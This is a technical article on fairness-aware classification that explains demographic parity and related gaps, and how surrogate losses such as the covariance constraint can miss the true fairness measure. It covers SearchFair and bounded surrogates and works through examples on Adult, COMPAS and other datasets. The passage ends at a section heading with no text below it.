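# Accuracy and fairness as joint training objectives, and how surrogate losses miss the fairness measure

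## The two objectives, and why training replaces both with stand-ins

Fairness-aware classification deals with automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or which defendants a court treats as high-risk. It aims to train a model that makes few mistakes and treats demographic groups alike. These goals often conflict, so many researchers treat them as separate objectives and try to map which combinations of accuracy and fairness a model can reach.

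The models are mostly binary classifiers, which sort cases into two classes. For example, a bank that lends to individuals has records of past borrowers. Each record contains features x (income, debts, years in the same job) and a label Y, which is +1 if the borrower repaid and −1 if not. Training produces a function f that turns a person's features into a real number f(x), the score. The bank lends if the score is above a threshold, such as zero, and refuses otherwise. The decision Ŷ is +1 for a loan and −1 for a refusal. The sensitive attribute A, such as sex, race or age band, defines the groups whose treatment the bank or a regulator wants to compare. Two groups, a and b, are enough to explain the ideas.

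Deleting the sensitive attribute from the data does not make the decisions fair. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) attributes this to redundant encodings, other features that often predict the attribute. A postcode, for example, can reveal a good deal about race. Most methods therefore use the attribute deliberately. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attribute-blind classifiers, which have access to the attribute only during training, from attribute-aware classifiers, which also receive it when making decisions and can, for instance, apply a different threshold to each group.

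### Error and four kinds of gap

The error rate is P(Ŷ ≠ Y), the share of people for whom the decision and the label disagree. Unfairness has no single counterpart to this. The usual measures each pick one rate and compare it across groups, and each gap is the absolute value of a difference:

- Demographic parity gap: P(Ŷ = +1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = +1 | A = b). This compares the shares of positive decisions.
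- Equal opportunity gap: P(Ŷ = +1 | Y = +1, A = a) − P(Ŷ = +1 | Y = +1, A = b). This makes the same comparison, but only among people whose true label is positive.
- Equalised odds gap: the larger of the equal opportunity gap and the matching gap among people with a negative label, P(Ŷ = +1 | Y = −1, A = a) − P(Ŷ = +1 | Y = −1, A = b). Exact equalised odds requires both to be zero. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) relaxes this to a maximum permitted violation.
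- Accuracy parity gap: P(Ŷ = Y | A = a) − P(Ŷ = Y | A = b). This compares the shares of correct decisions, and *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) lists it as equality of accuracy.

The four can differ widely for the same model. Suppose 100 people from each group apply for a loan, and 60 in group a and 40 in group b would repay it. In group a, the bank lends to 54 of the 60 who would repay and 10 of the 40 who would not. In group b, it lends to 28 of the 40 who would repay and 6 of the 60 who would not. That makes 34 wrong decisions out of 200, an error rate of 0.17.

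| Rate | Group a | Group b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans among all applicants | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Loans among those who would repay | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Loans among those who would default | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Correct decisions | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.02 |

This bank is nearly fair by accuracy parity, even though most of its mistakes in group a are loans to people who default and most in group b are refusals of people who would have repaid. Equal accuracy can hide this difference because both kinds of mistake count the same toward accuracy.

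Demographic parity has drawn the most criticism. Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work by Dwork and others, made two objections. First, the measure permits a bank to pick sound borrowers in one group and unsound ones in the other, as long as the percentages match. This can happen without ill will when there is little training data on one group. Second, a perfect classifier can violate demographic parity. If the bank above could foresee every repayment, it would lend to 60 people in group a and 40 in group b, giving a demographic parity gap of 0.20, while the other three gaps would be zero. Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds and equal opportunity partly because a perfectly accurate classifier always satisfies them.

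That advantage depends on the labels. *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning* (Liu and Vicente, 2020) notes that training data can carry the biases of the people who collected it, and a classifier that reproduces a biased label perfectly will have an equal opportunity gap of zero. Demographic parity does not use the label, so faulty labels cannot make a classifier look fair on that measure in the same way. The choice between the measures depends largely on how far one trusts the recorded outcomes.

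### Counts have no slope

All of these quantities are averages of indicator functions. An indicator function, written 1[·], equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. For n people the error rate is

error = (1/n) Σ 1[ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ],

and the difference behind the demographic parity gap, with n_a people in group a and n_b in group b, is

(1/n_a) Σ_{i in a} 1[f(xᵢ) > 0] − (1/n_b) Σ_{i in b} 1[f(xᵢ) > 0].

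For equal opportunity the sums run only over people with a positive label. For accuracy parity the indicator is 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ].

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a model, relies on the slope of the objective. At each step it computes how the objective would change if each parameter of f moved by a tiny amount, then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the objective. Suppose an applicant in group b has a score of −0.30, and a small change in the parameters raises it to −0.29. The bank still refuses the loan, so the error rate and the fairness gap don't change, and the slope is zero. The algorithm therefore gets no signal that −0.29 is closer to approval than −0.30. When the score crosses zero, the approval rate in group b jumps by 1/100 and the error rate changes by 1/200, but the slope is undefined at the jump.

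Song and colleagues describe a line of work that searches over the decisions directly, using mixed-integer programming, a family of methods for problems with yes-or-no variables. The computation becomes very heavy on large datasets. The most common approach instead replaces each indicator with a surrogate, a smooth function of the score.

### What an accuracy surrogate guarantees

The usual surrogate for the error rate is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y f(x))). The product y f(x), called the margin, is positive when the score has the same sign as the label, and it grows as the score moves further to the correct side. The loss falls at a rate of about 0.88 per unit of margin when the margin is −2, but only about 0.12 when it is +2. The people the model currently gets wrong therefore have the most influence on training, though the slope never reaches zero for anyone.

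The logistic loss is a safe replacement for the 0–1 count of errors because, after division by log 2, it is never smaller than that count. The scaled loss equals 1 at a margin of zero, about 3.07 at −2 and about 0.18 at +2. If it averages 0.12 over a set of people, the model is wrong about at most 12% of them.

The second property concerns what happens as training approaches the best possible value. Suppose that 70% of applicants with a certain profile repay. If the model gives all of them the score t, the expected logistic loss is 0.7 log(1 + e^−t) + 0.3 log(1 + e^t). This is smallest at t = log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, which is positive and so yields the correct decision. The minimum is 0.611. The best value available without a positive score is 0.693, at t = 0. A wrong decision therefore always costs something extra. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and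 Risk Bounds*, call a loss with this property classification-calibrated, and describe it as a pointwise form of Fisher consistency (the requirement that minimising the surrogate, with unlimited data and any function allowed, gives the best decisions). They proved that for every classifier f

ψ(R(f) − R\*) ≤ R_φ(f) − R_φ\*.

Here R(f) is the error rate, R\* is the lowest error rate that any function could reach, and R_φ(f) and R_φ\* are the corresponding values of the surrogate. ψ depends only on the surrogate. If the surrogate is calibrated, the excess error R(f) − R\* goes to zero as the right-hand side does.

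This second guarantee is limited even for accuracy, because it compares f with the best of all measurable functions, while real models come from narrower families, such as linear scores. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, argues that the classical notion is not relevant once the family is restricted, and develops bounds that take the family into account. The usual defence, as *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) explains, is that more data allows richer families, which eventually approach the set of all functions. The upper bound from the scaled logistic loss does not have this limitation, since it holds for any model.

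Fairness surrogates often lack even the upper bound. The simplest kind replaces the indicator 1[f(x) > 0] with the score f(x), which turns the demographic parity gap into a difference between the groups' average scores. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) describes this version and another that uses min(0, f(x)). *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) points out that the fairness surrogates in earlier work are not upper bounds on the indicator they replace. Using an upper bound on the indicator would not be enough either, because the gap is one group's rate minus the other's. Overestimating the subtracted rate makes the gap look smaller than it is, so a surrogate that never understates the gap would have to overestimate the first rate and underestimate the second.

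A model can therefore satisfy a fairness surrogate while its decisions remain unfair. The surrogate-fairness gap is the difference between the target fairness measure and the value its surrogate gives for the same model. *Fairness-aware Classification* (2018) shows that keeping the surrogate below a limit does not guarantee that the true difference stays below that limit, although the paper also derives bounds that can restore a guarantee. In experiments in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025), models trained with a smoothed step function as the surrogate came close to the desired limit on disparate impact (another name for a failure of demographic parity), but models trained with an unscaled sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, did not come near it.

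### Dominance and the Pareto front

Even with perfect measurements, someone would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness. In *Retiring Adult*, for example, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) trained a model on US census survey data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. It was right 81.7% of the time, with a demographic parity gap of 17.7 percentage points between white and Black people. Adjusting the model's thresholds reduced the gap to 0.3 points and the accuracy to 79.2%.

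Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on which other models are available. For example, four models might have these error rates and demographic parity gaps, in that order: model 1 (0.15, 0.20), model 2 (0.17, 0.10), model 3 (0.22, 0.02) and model 4 (0.18, 0.12). One model dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Model 2 dominates model 4 because it has a lower error rate and a smaller gap, so someone who cares only about these two measures has no reason to use model 4. Among the other three, switching models to improve one objective worsens the other.

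The Pareto front is the set of achievable pairs that no other achievable pair dominates. Here it consists of the pairs for the first three models. The front also shows how much extra error a smaller gap requires at each point. Moving from model 1 to model 2 adds 0.02 to the error and removes 0.10 of the gap. Moving to model 3 adds another 0.05 to the error and removes only 0.08 of the gap, so the second step adds about three times as much error per unit of gap removed.

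There are two standard ways to turn a pair of objectives into something a single training run can handle. The weighted sum minimises

error + λ × unfairness,

where the trade-off weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much a unit of unfairness counts. With the four models above, the minimum is model 1 for λ below 0.2, model 2 for λ between 0.2 and 0.625, and model 3 beyond that. Model 4 never wins. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) uses a version of this for a lending institution, which maximises its utility minus λ times a penalty on the difference in acceptance rates. At λ = 0 the solution is the policy with the highest utility, and as λ grows it approaches exact parity. A weighted sum can miss parts of a front, however, depending on the front's shape.

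The ε-constraint method minimises the error among models whose unfairness is at most a chosen limit ε, then repeats this for other limits. In the example, it selects model 2 when ε = 0.15 and model 3 when ε = 0.05. A limit is easier to explain than a weight because ε is in the same units as the gap. This advantage disappears if training enforces the limit on a loose surrogate instead of the gap.

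Both methods can work for a decision-maker who has already fixed a preference, since each value of λ or ε produces one model. Liu and Vicente object that this requires knowing beforehand what level of unfairness is reasonable, which varies with the measure and the dataset, and that it limits the information given to decision-makers. They prefer to compute the whole front first and let people choose a point after seeing it. In the example, a manager who would have insisted on a gap of 0.02 might accept 0.10 after seeing how much accuracy would be lost by going from 0.10 to 0.02. The argument is weaker where a law or a contract already sets the limit, because most of the front then exceeds it.

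Running either method over many values of λ or ε also produces a set of points to choose from, so the difference is when the choice is made. The surrogates matter in both cases. Liu and Vicente optimise the logistic loss and a smooth stand-in for the demographic parity gap. A model that no other model dominates on those two functions may still have lower accuracy and a larger demographic parity gap than another model when both measures are computed from actual decisions.

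### The shared datasets

Much of the evidence on these trade-offs comes from a few datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) surveyed articles from 2014 to June 2021 and found 118 uses of the Adult income data and 81 of the COMPAS data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) still lists these two and a German credit dataset as the most common test cases.

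The Adult dataset covers 48,842 people from a 1994 US census survey, and models trained on it predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. That threshold is the dataset's best-documented fault. Ding and colleagues found that it sat at the 76th percentile of income overall, but at the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women, so a model can be right about most members of those groups by predicting a low income. When they rebuilt the data with a threshold near $25,000, reaching demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy considerably more. Results on Adult may therefore understate how much accuracy a model would lose by meeting these fairness criteria at a more ordinary threshold.

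COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The COMPAS dataset, which the news organisation ProPublica built in 2016, covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the usual task is to predict recidivism within two years. The positive label marks reoffending, so a "positive decision" harms the defendant unless a researcher reverses the coding.

The label also has problems. Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica had wrongly kept 998 recidivists in its two-year file of 7,214 people. This raised the recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but had little effect on overall accuracy or on false positive and false negative rates. A more serious problem is that the label records re-arrest, although the quantity of interest is re-offending. Bao, Zhou and colleagues argue in *It's COMPASlicated* that the difference between the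 two correlates with race, because policing varies by place, and that such data is poorly suited to benchmarking.

Ding and colleagues proposed the American Community Survey tasks as a replacement for Adult. The tasks cover income, employment, public health insurance, moving house and commuting time, and each includes between about 620,000 and 3.2 million people in the 2018 data. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) is a recent paper that uses them. All the data comes from the United States, and results vary widely between states. Adjusting thresholds to reach demographic parity on the income task lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by close to 5% in others. Some tasks also leave little room for a model to improve on always giving the more common answer. On the moving house task, that answer is right 73.6% of the time, and the best model Ding and colleagues tried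 reached 75.7%.

Two papers that name the same dataset may have prepared it differently. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 59 publications on COMPAS whose handling of race they could reconstruct. Only one kept all six racial categories, and 53 reduced them to two groups. They then took a bank marketing dataset, prepared it in the seven ways they had found in the literature, and ranked 13 models on each version. Across versions, the average correlation was 0.75 between rankings by predictive performance but only 0.04 between rankings by equalised odds, so the fairest model under one preparation could be among the least fair under another.

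## A linear constraint that unfair classifiers can satisfy

The simplest fairness surrogate replaces each yes-or-no decision with the score used to make it. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) uses this idea to train logistic regression and support vector machine classifiers, limiting the covariance between the sensitive attribute and the score. The method is fast and sometimes works well, but a classifier can meet the limit exactly while approving one group three times as often as the other.

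### From the gap to the covariance

Let zᵢ be 1 for people in group a and 0 for people in group b, and let z̄ be its average, n_a/n. A single sum over all n people then gives the difference between the two approval rates:

(n / (n_a n_b)) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) 1[f(xᵢ) > 0].

For someone in group a, zᵢ − z̄ equals n_b/n, so that person's decision has a weight of 1/n_a. For someone in group b, zᵢ − z̄ equals −n_a/n, so the weight is −1/n_b. The demographic parity gap has the same weights.

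Replacing the indicator with the score f(xᵢ) turns the sum into the mean score of group a minus the mean score of group b. Zafar and colleagues also drop the factor in front and divide by n, which leaves the covariance:

(1/n) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) f(xᵢ).

As *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* sets out, the covariance between group membership and the classifier's score equals n_a n_b / n² times the difference between the two groups' mean scores, where n_a and n_b are the group sizes and n is their sum. With groups of equal size, that is a quarter of the difference. Training minimises the logistic loss while keeping the covariance between −c and c, where c is a limit the user chooses. This is the ε-constraint method with surrogates for both accuracy and fairness.

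The main attraction of the constraint is that it keeps the training problem convex, so every local minimum is also a global one and a standard solver can find the best solution. The problem stays convex because a linear model's score is a weighted sum of the features, which makes the covariance linear in the weights, and so are the two limits on it. Zafar and colleagues point out that each solution is therefore Pareto optimal, though only in terms of the two surrogates.

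The method also works for attribute-blind classifiers, which matters where the law forbids basing decisions on the sensitive attribute. It can handle several attributes at once, with a pair of limits for each. It can also be reversed to minimise the covariance while keeping the loss within a chosen percentage of its lowest value. Zafar and colleagues designed this version for employers who may defend some disparity as a business necessity but must show that it is as small as possible.

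### Eight people

Suppose a bank scores four applicants from each group.

| Group | Scores | Mean score | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1, 1, −3 | 0 | 3/4 |
| b | −1, −1, −1, 3 | 0 | 1/4 |

The covariance is zero because one very low score offsets three modest approvals in group a, and one very high score offsets three modest refusals in group b. The model therefore meets even the strictest covariance limit, but its demographic parity gap is 0.50.

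The constraint can also exclude fair models. If the scores were 3, 3, −1, −1 in group a and 1, 1, −1, −1 in group b, the bank would approve half of each group. But the mean scores would be 1 and 0, so the covariance would be 0.25, which breaks a limit of 0.1. *On Convexity and Bounds of Fairness-aware Classification* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2019) gives an example of each failure. One classifier has a surrogate value of 0 and a true gap of 0.25, and another has a surrogate value of 0.5 and no gap.

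Dividing all eight scores in the second example by 10 would reduce the covariance to 0.025 without changing any decision. Because the covariance scales with the scores, a nonzero limit on it doesn't correspond to a fixed limit on the gap. In tests on the Adult data and a law school dataset, *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* found that a covariance limit could control disparate impact, but that it was hard to choose the limit that would produce a desired level.

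Zafar, Valera and colleagues, who introduced the constraint, acknowledge this problem in a longer 2019 article with the same main title. They call the covariance a proxy because equal approval rates imply a covariance near zero, but not the reverse. Their counterexample has ten men, half of them approved, and six women, five with a score of −1 and one with a score of 5. The covariance is zero, although the approval rates are 0.50 for men and 0.17 for women. They treat this as an outlier problem, noting that outliers can damage any learning task and that one might remove them before training.

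### The intercept has no effect

The most detailed criticism of the constraint comes from Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*. One of their results concerns the intercept, the constant term in a score. Adding a constant k to every score changes the covariance by

(k/n) Σ (zᵢ − z̄),

which is zero because the zᵢ sum to n z̄. Both group means rise by k, and the difference between them stays the same. The approval rates can change a great deal, however. Here are the eight applicants again, with different constants added:

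| Added to every score | Approved in a | Approved in b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The covariance is zero in every row, while the gap ranges from 0 to 0.50 and the favoured group switches twice. The constraint does not affect the intercept, so training sets the intercept to whatever value gives the lowest loss. A bank that raises its threshold after training because money is short may also open a large gap without changing the covariance.

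Lohaus and colleagues also prove the result for a related constraint that Donini and others proposed in 2018 for equal opportunity. Donini and others gave a condition under which the true gap stays close to the surrogate, but it is hard to impose during training, so they checked it afterwards. Lohaus and colleagues note that by then one can compute the gap itself and doesn't need the bound.

### Why flexible models escape the constraint

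Lohaus and colleagues next tested the constraint in models of different complexity. Their classifier scores each person by adding up that person's similarities to a set of reference people, each multiplied by a learned weight. They measured similarity with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which falls quickly with distance, so each weight mainly affects the scores of people close to that reference person. A regularisation term, β times the squared size of the weights, penalises complicated solutions, so a small β allows a very flexible model.

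They trained many such classifiers on 1,000 people from the Adult data, varying both β and the limit on the difference between the mean scores. A stricter limit reduced the demographic parity gap on test data when β was large, but had no effect when β was small. The model's fairness depended mostly on β, the regularisation setting, which is meant to prevent overfitting.

A larger experiment, with 10,000 training points, shows the mismatch. On test data, the RBF model without a constraint had a demographic parity gap of 0.21 and a difference of 0.52 between the groups' mean scores. The method of Zafar and colleagues, with the limit set to zero, reduced the difference between the means to 0.02 but the parity gap only to 0.20.

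Lohaus and colleagues explain that a flexible model can change the scores of a few selected people. Suppose each group has 100 people, and the mean score is 0.4 higher in group a. Raising one person's score in group b by 40 makes the means equal. If the model had already approved that person, no decision changes.

This may not reduce accuracy either. Lohaus and colleagues trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which is zero for anyone whose score is on the correct side of the threshold by at least 1. Raising a sound borrower's score from 2 to 42 therefore leaves the loss at zero. Only the regularisation term penalises such an extreme score, which would explain why β mattered so much. A linear model is less able to push individual scores to such extremes, because changing the weight on a feature such as income changes almost everyone's score.

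Cleaning the data beforehand therefore only partly solves the outlier problem, because the extreme values that matter are the model's scores. A flexible model can produce extreme scores from ordinary data because they help it meet the constraint. One alternative is to replace the score with a bounded function of it, such as a sigmoid, so that no single person can offset many others.

### Two closer approximations

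Zafar and colleagues also developed a version for gaps in error rates. It replaces the score with min(0, y f(x)), which is zero for people the model classifies correctly and negative for everyone else. The corresponding surrogate for demographic parity is min(0, f(x)). Raising the score of someone the model already approves then leaves the constraint unchanged, but the intercept does affect it.

The eight applicants still satisfy the constraint. The values become 0, 0, 0, −3 in group a and −1, −1, −1, 0 in group b, so both averages are −0.75. Adding 0.5 to every score changes no decisions, but the averages become −0.625 in group a and −0.375 in group b, so the constraint no longer holds exactly.

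The closer fit also makes training harder, because the constraint is now the difference between two curved functions, which is generally not convex. The usual solvers are heuristics that may stop at a local optimum, so Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that the solution is no longer guaranteed to be Pareto optimal.

The linear constraint can still work in practice. On the COMPAS data, a logistic regression without constraints had an accuracy of 0.664. It missed 32% of Black defendants who went on to reoffend and 61% of white defendants who did, an equal opportunity gap of 0.29. With the constraint on this error rate, and with race as an input, the gap fell to 0.01 and accuracy fell only to 0.656.

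Wu and colleagues wanted a convex problem with a guarantee. Their first step removes the subtraction that makes the gap so hard to bound. The approval rate in group b is 1 minus the refusal rate, so the difference between the approval rates equals

(approval rate in a) + (refusal rate in b) − 1.

Both rates now have a plus sign, so overestimating each of them overestimates the difference. For example, replacing the approval indicator with max(0, 1 + f(x)) and the refusal indicator with max(0, 1 − f(x)) gives a convex upper bound U on the difference. Using min(1, f(x)) and min(1, −f(x)) instead gives a lower bound L. If U is at most τ and L is at least −τ, the true gap cannot exceed τ.

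The bounds are far apart. For any score t, max(0, 1 + t) is at least 1 more than min(1, t). The same holds for the refusal terms, so U − L is always at least 2. No model can therefore meet both conditions when τ is below 1, and a limit of 1 is useless because the fairness gap can never exceed 1.

Wu and colleagues prove that somewhat looser limits on U and L are enough for the guarantee. For the functions above, their limits are U ≤ τ + 1 − G and L ≥ −(τ + 1 − G), where G is the largest gap that any classifier could produce on the data. Since U − L is at least 2, both can hold only if τ ≥ G, so the guarantee covers only limits on the gap that every classifier already meets. Wu and colleagues calculated G as 0.967 on the Adult data.

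Lohaus and colleagues had the same problem in an experiment on a synthetic dataset of 600 points, where no solution existed for any τ up to 1.13. When they allowed only one group to have an advantage, no solution existed until the limit on that advantage exceeded 1.95.

Wu and colleagues reported smaller gaps on the Adult data and a Dutch census dataset than either version of the covariance method achieved. They got these results by adjusting the limits on U and L directly, not by using the limits that carry the guarantee. Their experiments are evidence that the bounds are useful as surrogates but do not show that the guarantee works in practice.

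### SearchFair

Lohaus and colleagues proposed a different way to use a convex surrogate. Their method, SearchFair, trains a series of models and measures the true gap of each one. The surrogate only has to push the model in the right direction. For a given weight λ, training minimises

accuracy loss + λ R(f) + β × (squared size of the weights),

where R(f) is a convex approximation of the approval rate in group a minus the approval rate in group b. R has a sign, unlike most fairness penalties. If the model favours group a when λ is zero, increasing λ shifts the advantage towards group b. Nothing stops this shift at equality, so a large enough λ usually produces a model that favours group b. An absolute value would instead steer training towards the point where the surrogate is zero, whatever the true gap is there.

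The main theorem behind SearchFair states that the true difference between the approval rates varies continuously with λ. If the difference is positive at one value of λ and negative at another, it must be exactly zero somewhere between them. SearchFair looks for that point by bisection. In each round, it trains a model at the midpoint by solving a convex problem, checks which group the decisions favour, and keeps the half of the interval where the sign changes. Ten rounds narrow the interval to less than a thousandth of its original width.

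The proof first shows that a small change in λ produces only a small change in the model. This step requires the surrogate to stay between −B and B and the objective to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least m everywhere. The objective is strongly convex because it includes the squared size of the weights. Changing λ by d then moves the solution by at most √(8Bd/m). The proof next shows that a small change in the model alters few decisions, which requires that practically nobody has a score of exactly zero. The theorem also assumes that the features have a well-behaved probability density.

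These conditions are mild, but the theorem leaves some practical problems open:

- It concerns the whole population, whereas SearchFair measures the gap on a sample. In a sample the gap moves in small jumps, and a model that is fair on the training data may be less fair on new data.
- The search needs two starting values of λ that favour different groups. Lohaus and colleagues found that 0 and 1 usually work. If they don't, one has to try another range or another surrogate.
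- The theorem does not cover accuracy. Approving everyone or refusing everyone has a gap of zero, and the search may end close to such a model.

### Results on real data

Lohaus and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets, using attribute-blind models with either a linear or an RBF kernel. Besides Adult and COMPAS, the datasets cover Dutch census records, German credit applicants, crime in US communities, and celebrity photographs (CelebA). The CelebA task was to use other labelled attributes to predict whether someone is smiling. The table shows the demographic parity gap followed by the error rate, both on test data and averaged over ten runs. "Linear constraint" is the method of Zafar and colleagues with a limit of zero.

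| Dataset and kernel | No constraint | Linear constraint | SearchFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, linear | 0.25 / 0.19 | 0.00 / 0.24 | 0.00 / 0.24 |
| Adult, RBF | 0.21 / 0.18 | 0.20 / 0.18 | 0.01 / 0.24 |
| Dutch, linear | 0.17 / 0.19 | 0.03 / 0.23 | 0.02 / 0.23 |
| Dutch, RBF | 0.16 / 0.19 | 0.13 / 0.20 | 0.02 / 0.23 |
| CelebA, linear | 0.25 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.02 / 0.19 |
| CelebA, RBF | 0.20 / 0.15 | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.01 / 0.17 |
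| COMPAS, linear | 0.20 / 0.34 | 0.03 / 0.42 | 0.03 / 0.45 |
| COMPAS, RBF | 0.20 / 0.32 | 0.12 / 0.35 | 0.07 / 0.40 |
| Communities, linear | 0.65 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.27 | 0.01 / 0.33 |
| Communities, RBF | 0.67 / 0.14 | 0.45 / 0.20 | 0.02 / 0.32 |
| German credit, linear | 0.05 / 0.25 | 0.07 / 0.25 | 0.04 / 0.26 |
| German credit, RBF | 0.05 / 0.25 | 0.06 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.25 |

SearchFair was much better at reducing the gap in flexible models. Only a non-convex method by Cotter and others matched it overall. No method made a clear difference on the German data, which had just 700 training points and a small gap to begin with.

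SearchFair succeeded most clearly on CelebA, where it nearly eliminated the gap while increasing error by two or three percentage points. The linear constraint failed there even with a linear kernel. The mean scores of the linear model that met the constraint differed by only 0.02, but its gap was 0.21. SearchFair's linear model had a gap of 0.02, but its mean scores differed by 0.42, so a strict limit on that difference would have excluded it.

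The results on Adult are less impressive than they look from the gaps alone. A model gets an error rate of 0.24 by predicting a low income for everyone, and Lohaus and colleagues acknowledge that every method that achieved demographic parity there nearly did this. Parity on these data does not seem to require it. Zafar and colleagues reported an error rate of about 0.17 with a gap of 0.01 after giving men and women different thresholds, although their models had more features and this method uses a person's sex when deciding. SearchFair's error on the communities data, 0.32 to 0.33, was also close to the 0.34 of a constant prediction.

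On COMPAS with a linear kernel, the older linear constraint produced the same gap as SearchFair with a lower error rate. SearchFair also did worse on equal opportunity in some cases. With the RBF kernel on the communities data, it left an equal opportunity gap of 0.30, the same as the linear constraint. Sampling error is a plausible cause, because that training set has only 1,500 communities and the measure uses only those with a positive label.

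The comparison also depends on how β and the kernel width are chosen. Lohaus and colleagues chose the most accurate settings, which favours flexible models and so disadvantages the linear constraint. They also tried a procedure from Donini and others that picks the fairest settings among those with at least 90% of the best accuracy. The linear constraint then did about as well as SearchFair on most datasets, though it still failed on CelebA with a linear kernel. Lohaus and colleagues object that it is then unclear whether the constraint or the choice of settings made the model fair. That is a good reason not to credit the constraint for the fairness, but it matters less to someone who only needs a fair model and has checked its decisions.

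### Where the linear constraint works

The constraint is most reliable when the scores in both groups have roughly the same distribution apart from their average. Equal means then imply equal approval rates at every threshold, so it doesn't matter that the intercept drops out. But if the scores are normally distributed with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 2 in the other, a threshold 1 above the mean approves about 16% of the first group and 31% of the second, a gap of 15 percentage points even though the covariance is zero.

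Simple models on ordinary tabular data often seem close enough to the favourable case. In experiments by Zafar and colleagues, logistic regression on the Adult dataset initially predicted a high income for 8% of women and 26% of men. Tightening the limit on covariance steadily reduced this gap, to roughly zero at zero covariance, and results on test data closely matched those on training data. The same pattern held on a bank marketing dataset with age as the sensitive attribute.

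Even with logistic regression, the constraint did not always bring the gap close to zero when the model could use the sensitive attribute as an input. The constrained model reached an accuracy of 0.908 with a gap of 0.01 on the bank data, but a gap of 0.09 remained on Adult.

Zafar and colleagues also report that switching between linear and RBF kernels made little difference on these two datasets. This appears to conflict with the RBF results on Adult in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*. The two teams used different features and tuning procedures. Zafar and colleagues may also have regularised more strongly, which could explain the difference, given how much the regularisation parameter β affected the results in the later paper.

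The constraint sometimes works in neural networks too. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* used a network with two hidden layers on the Adult dataset, and tightening the covariance limit reduced disparate impact. The network's final layer keeps its output between 0 and 1, which may have helped by preventing extreme scores.

Researchers still use the linear surrogate where simple computation matters. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026), which handles streaming data, penalises the squared covariance between group membership and a linear score. It warns that equal mean scores do not imply equal decision rates, and that a lower penalty may not mean a smaller gap. The true gap is easy to check, since computing it only requires counting the finished model's decisions.

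## Bounded surrogates and the size of the gap

The linear constraint can fail because one person's score can be arbitrarily large. A bounded surrogate such as the sigmoid, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), keeps each person's contribution between 0 and 1. In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues compared bounded and unbounded surrogates on the Adult, COMPAS and bank marketing data, and the bounded ones generally left smaller demographic parity gaps. But training depends on the surrogate's slope, and the more closely a surrogate follows the yes-or-no decision, the less slope it has for most people.

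### Two parts of the true gap

Let D be the approval rate in group a minus the approval rate in group b. A surrogate φ replaces each decision with φ(f(x)), which gives D_φ, the average of φ in group a minus its average in group b. Yao and colleagues write the true difference as

D = D_φ + (D − D_φ).

The second part is the surrogate-fairness gap. Written out, it is

(1/n_a) Σ_{i in a} (1[f(xᵢ) > 0] − φ(f(xᵢ))) − (1/n_b) Σ_{i in b} (1[f(xᵢ) > 0] − φ(f(xᵢ))).

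Each bracket is the surrogate's error for one person. The errors cancel if their average is the same in both groups, and otherwise the total is wrong. Even a crude surrogate can therefore give the right total.

The eight applicants from the previous section show how this happens. Group a had scores of 1, 1, 1 and −3, group b had −1, −1, −1 and 3, and the true gap was 0.50. With the linear surrogate φ(t) = t, the errors are 0, 0, 0 and 3 in group a and 1, 1, 1 and −2 in group b. These errors average 0.75 and 0.25, so the surrogate-fairness gap is 0.50 and D_φ is zero. The sigmoid's values average 0.56 in group a and 0.44 in group b, so D_φ is 0.12 and the surrogate-fairness gap is 0.38.

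Training reduces only D_φ, because only D_φ is in the objective. The surrogate-fairness gap, D − D_φ, contains the indicator, so gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. A change in the parameters that lowers D_φ may leave this gap unchanged or even increase it. The true gap, |D|, is at most |D_φ| + |D − D_φ|, so a small surrogate value guarantees fair decisions only if the surrogate-fairness gap is also small.

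### People far from the boundary

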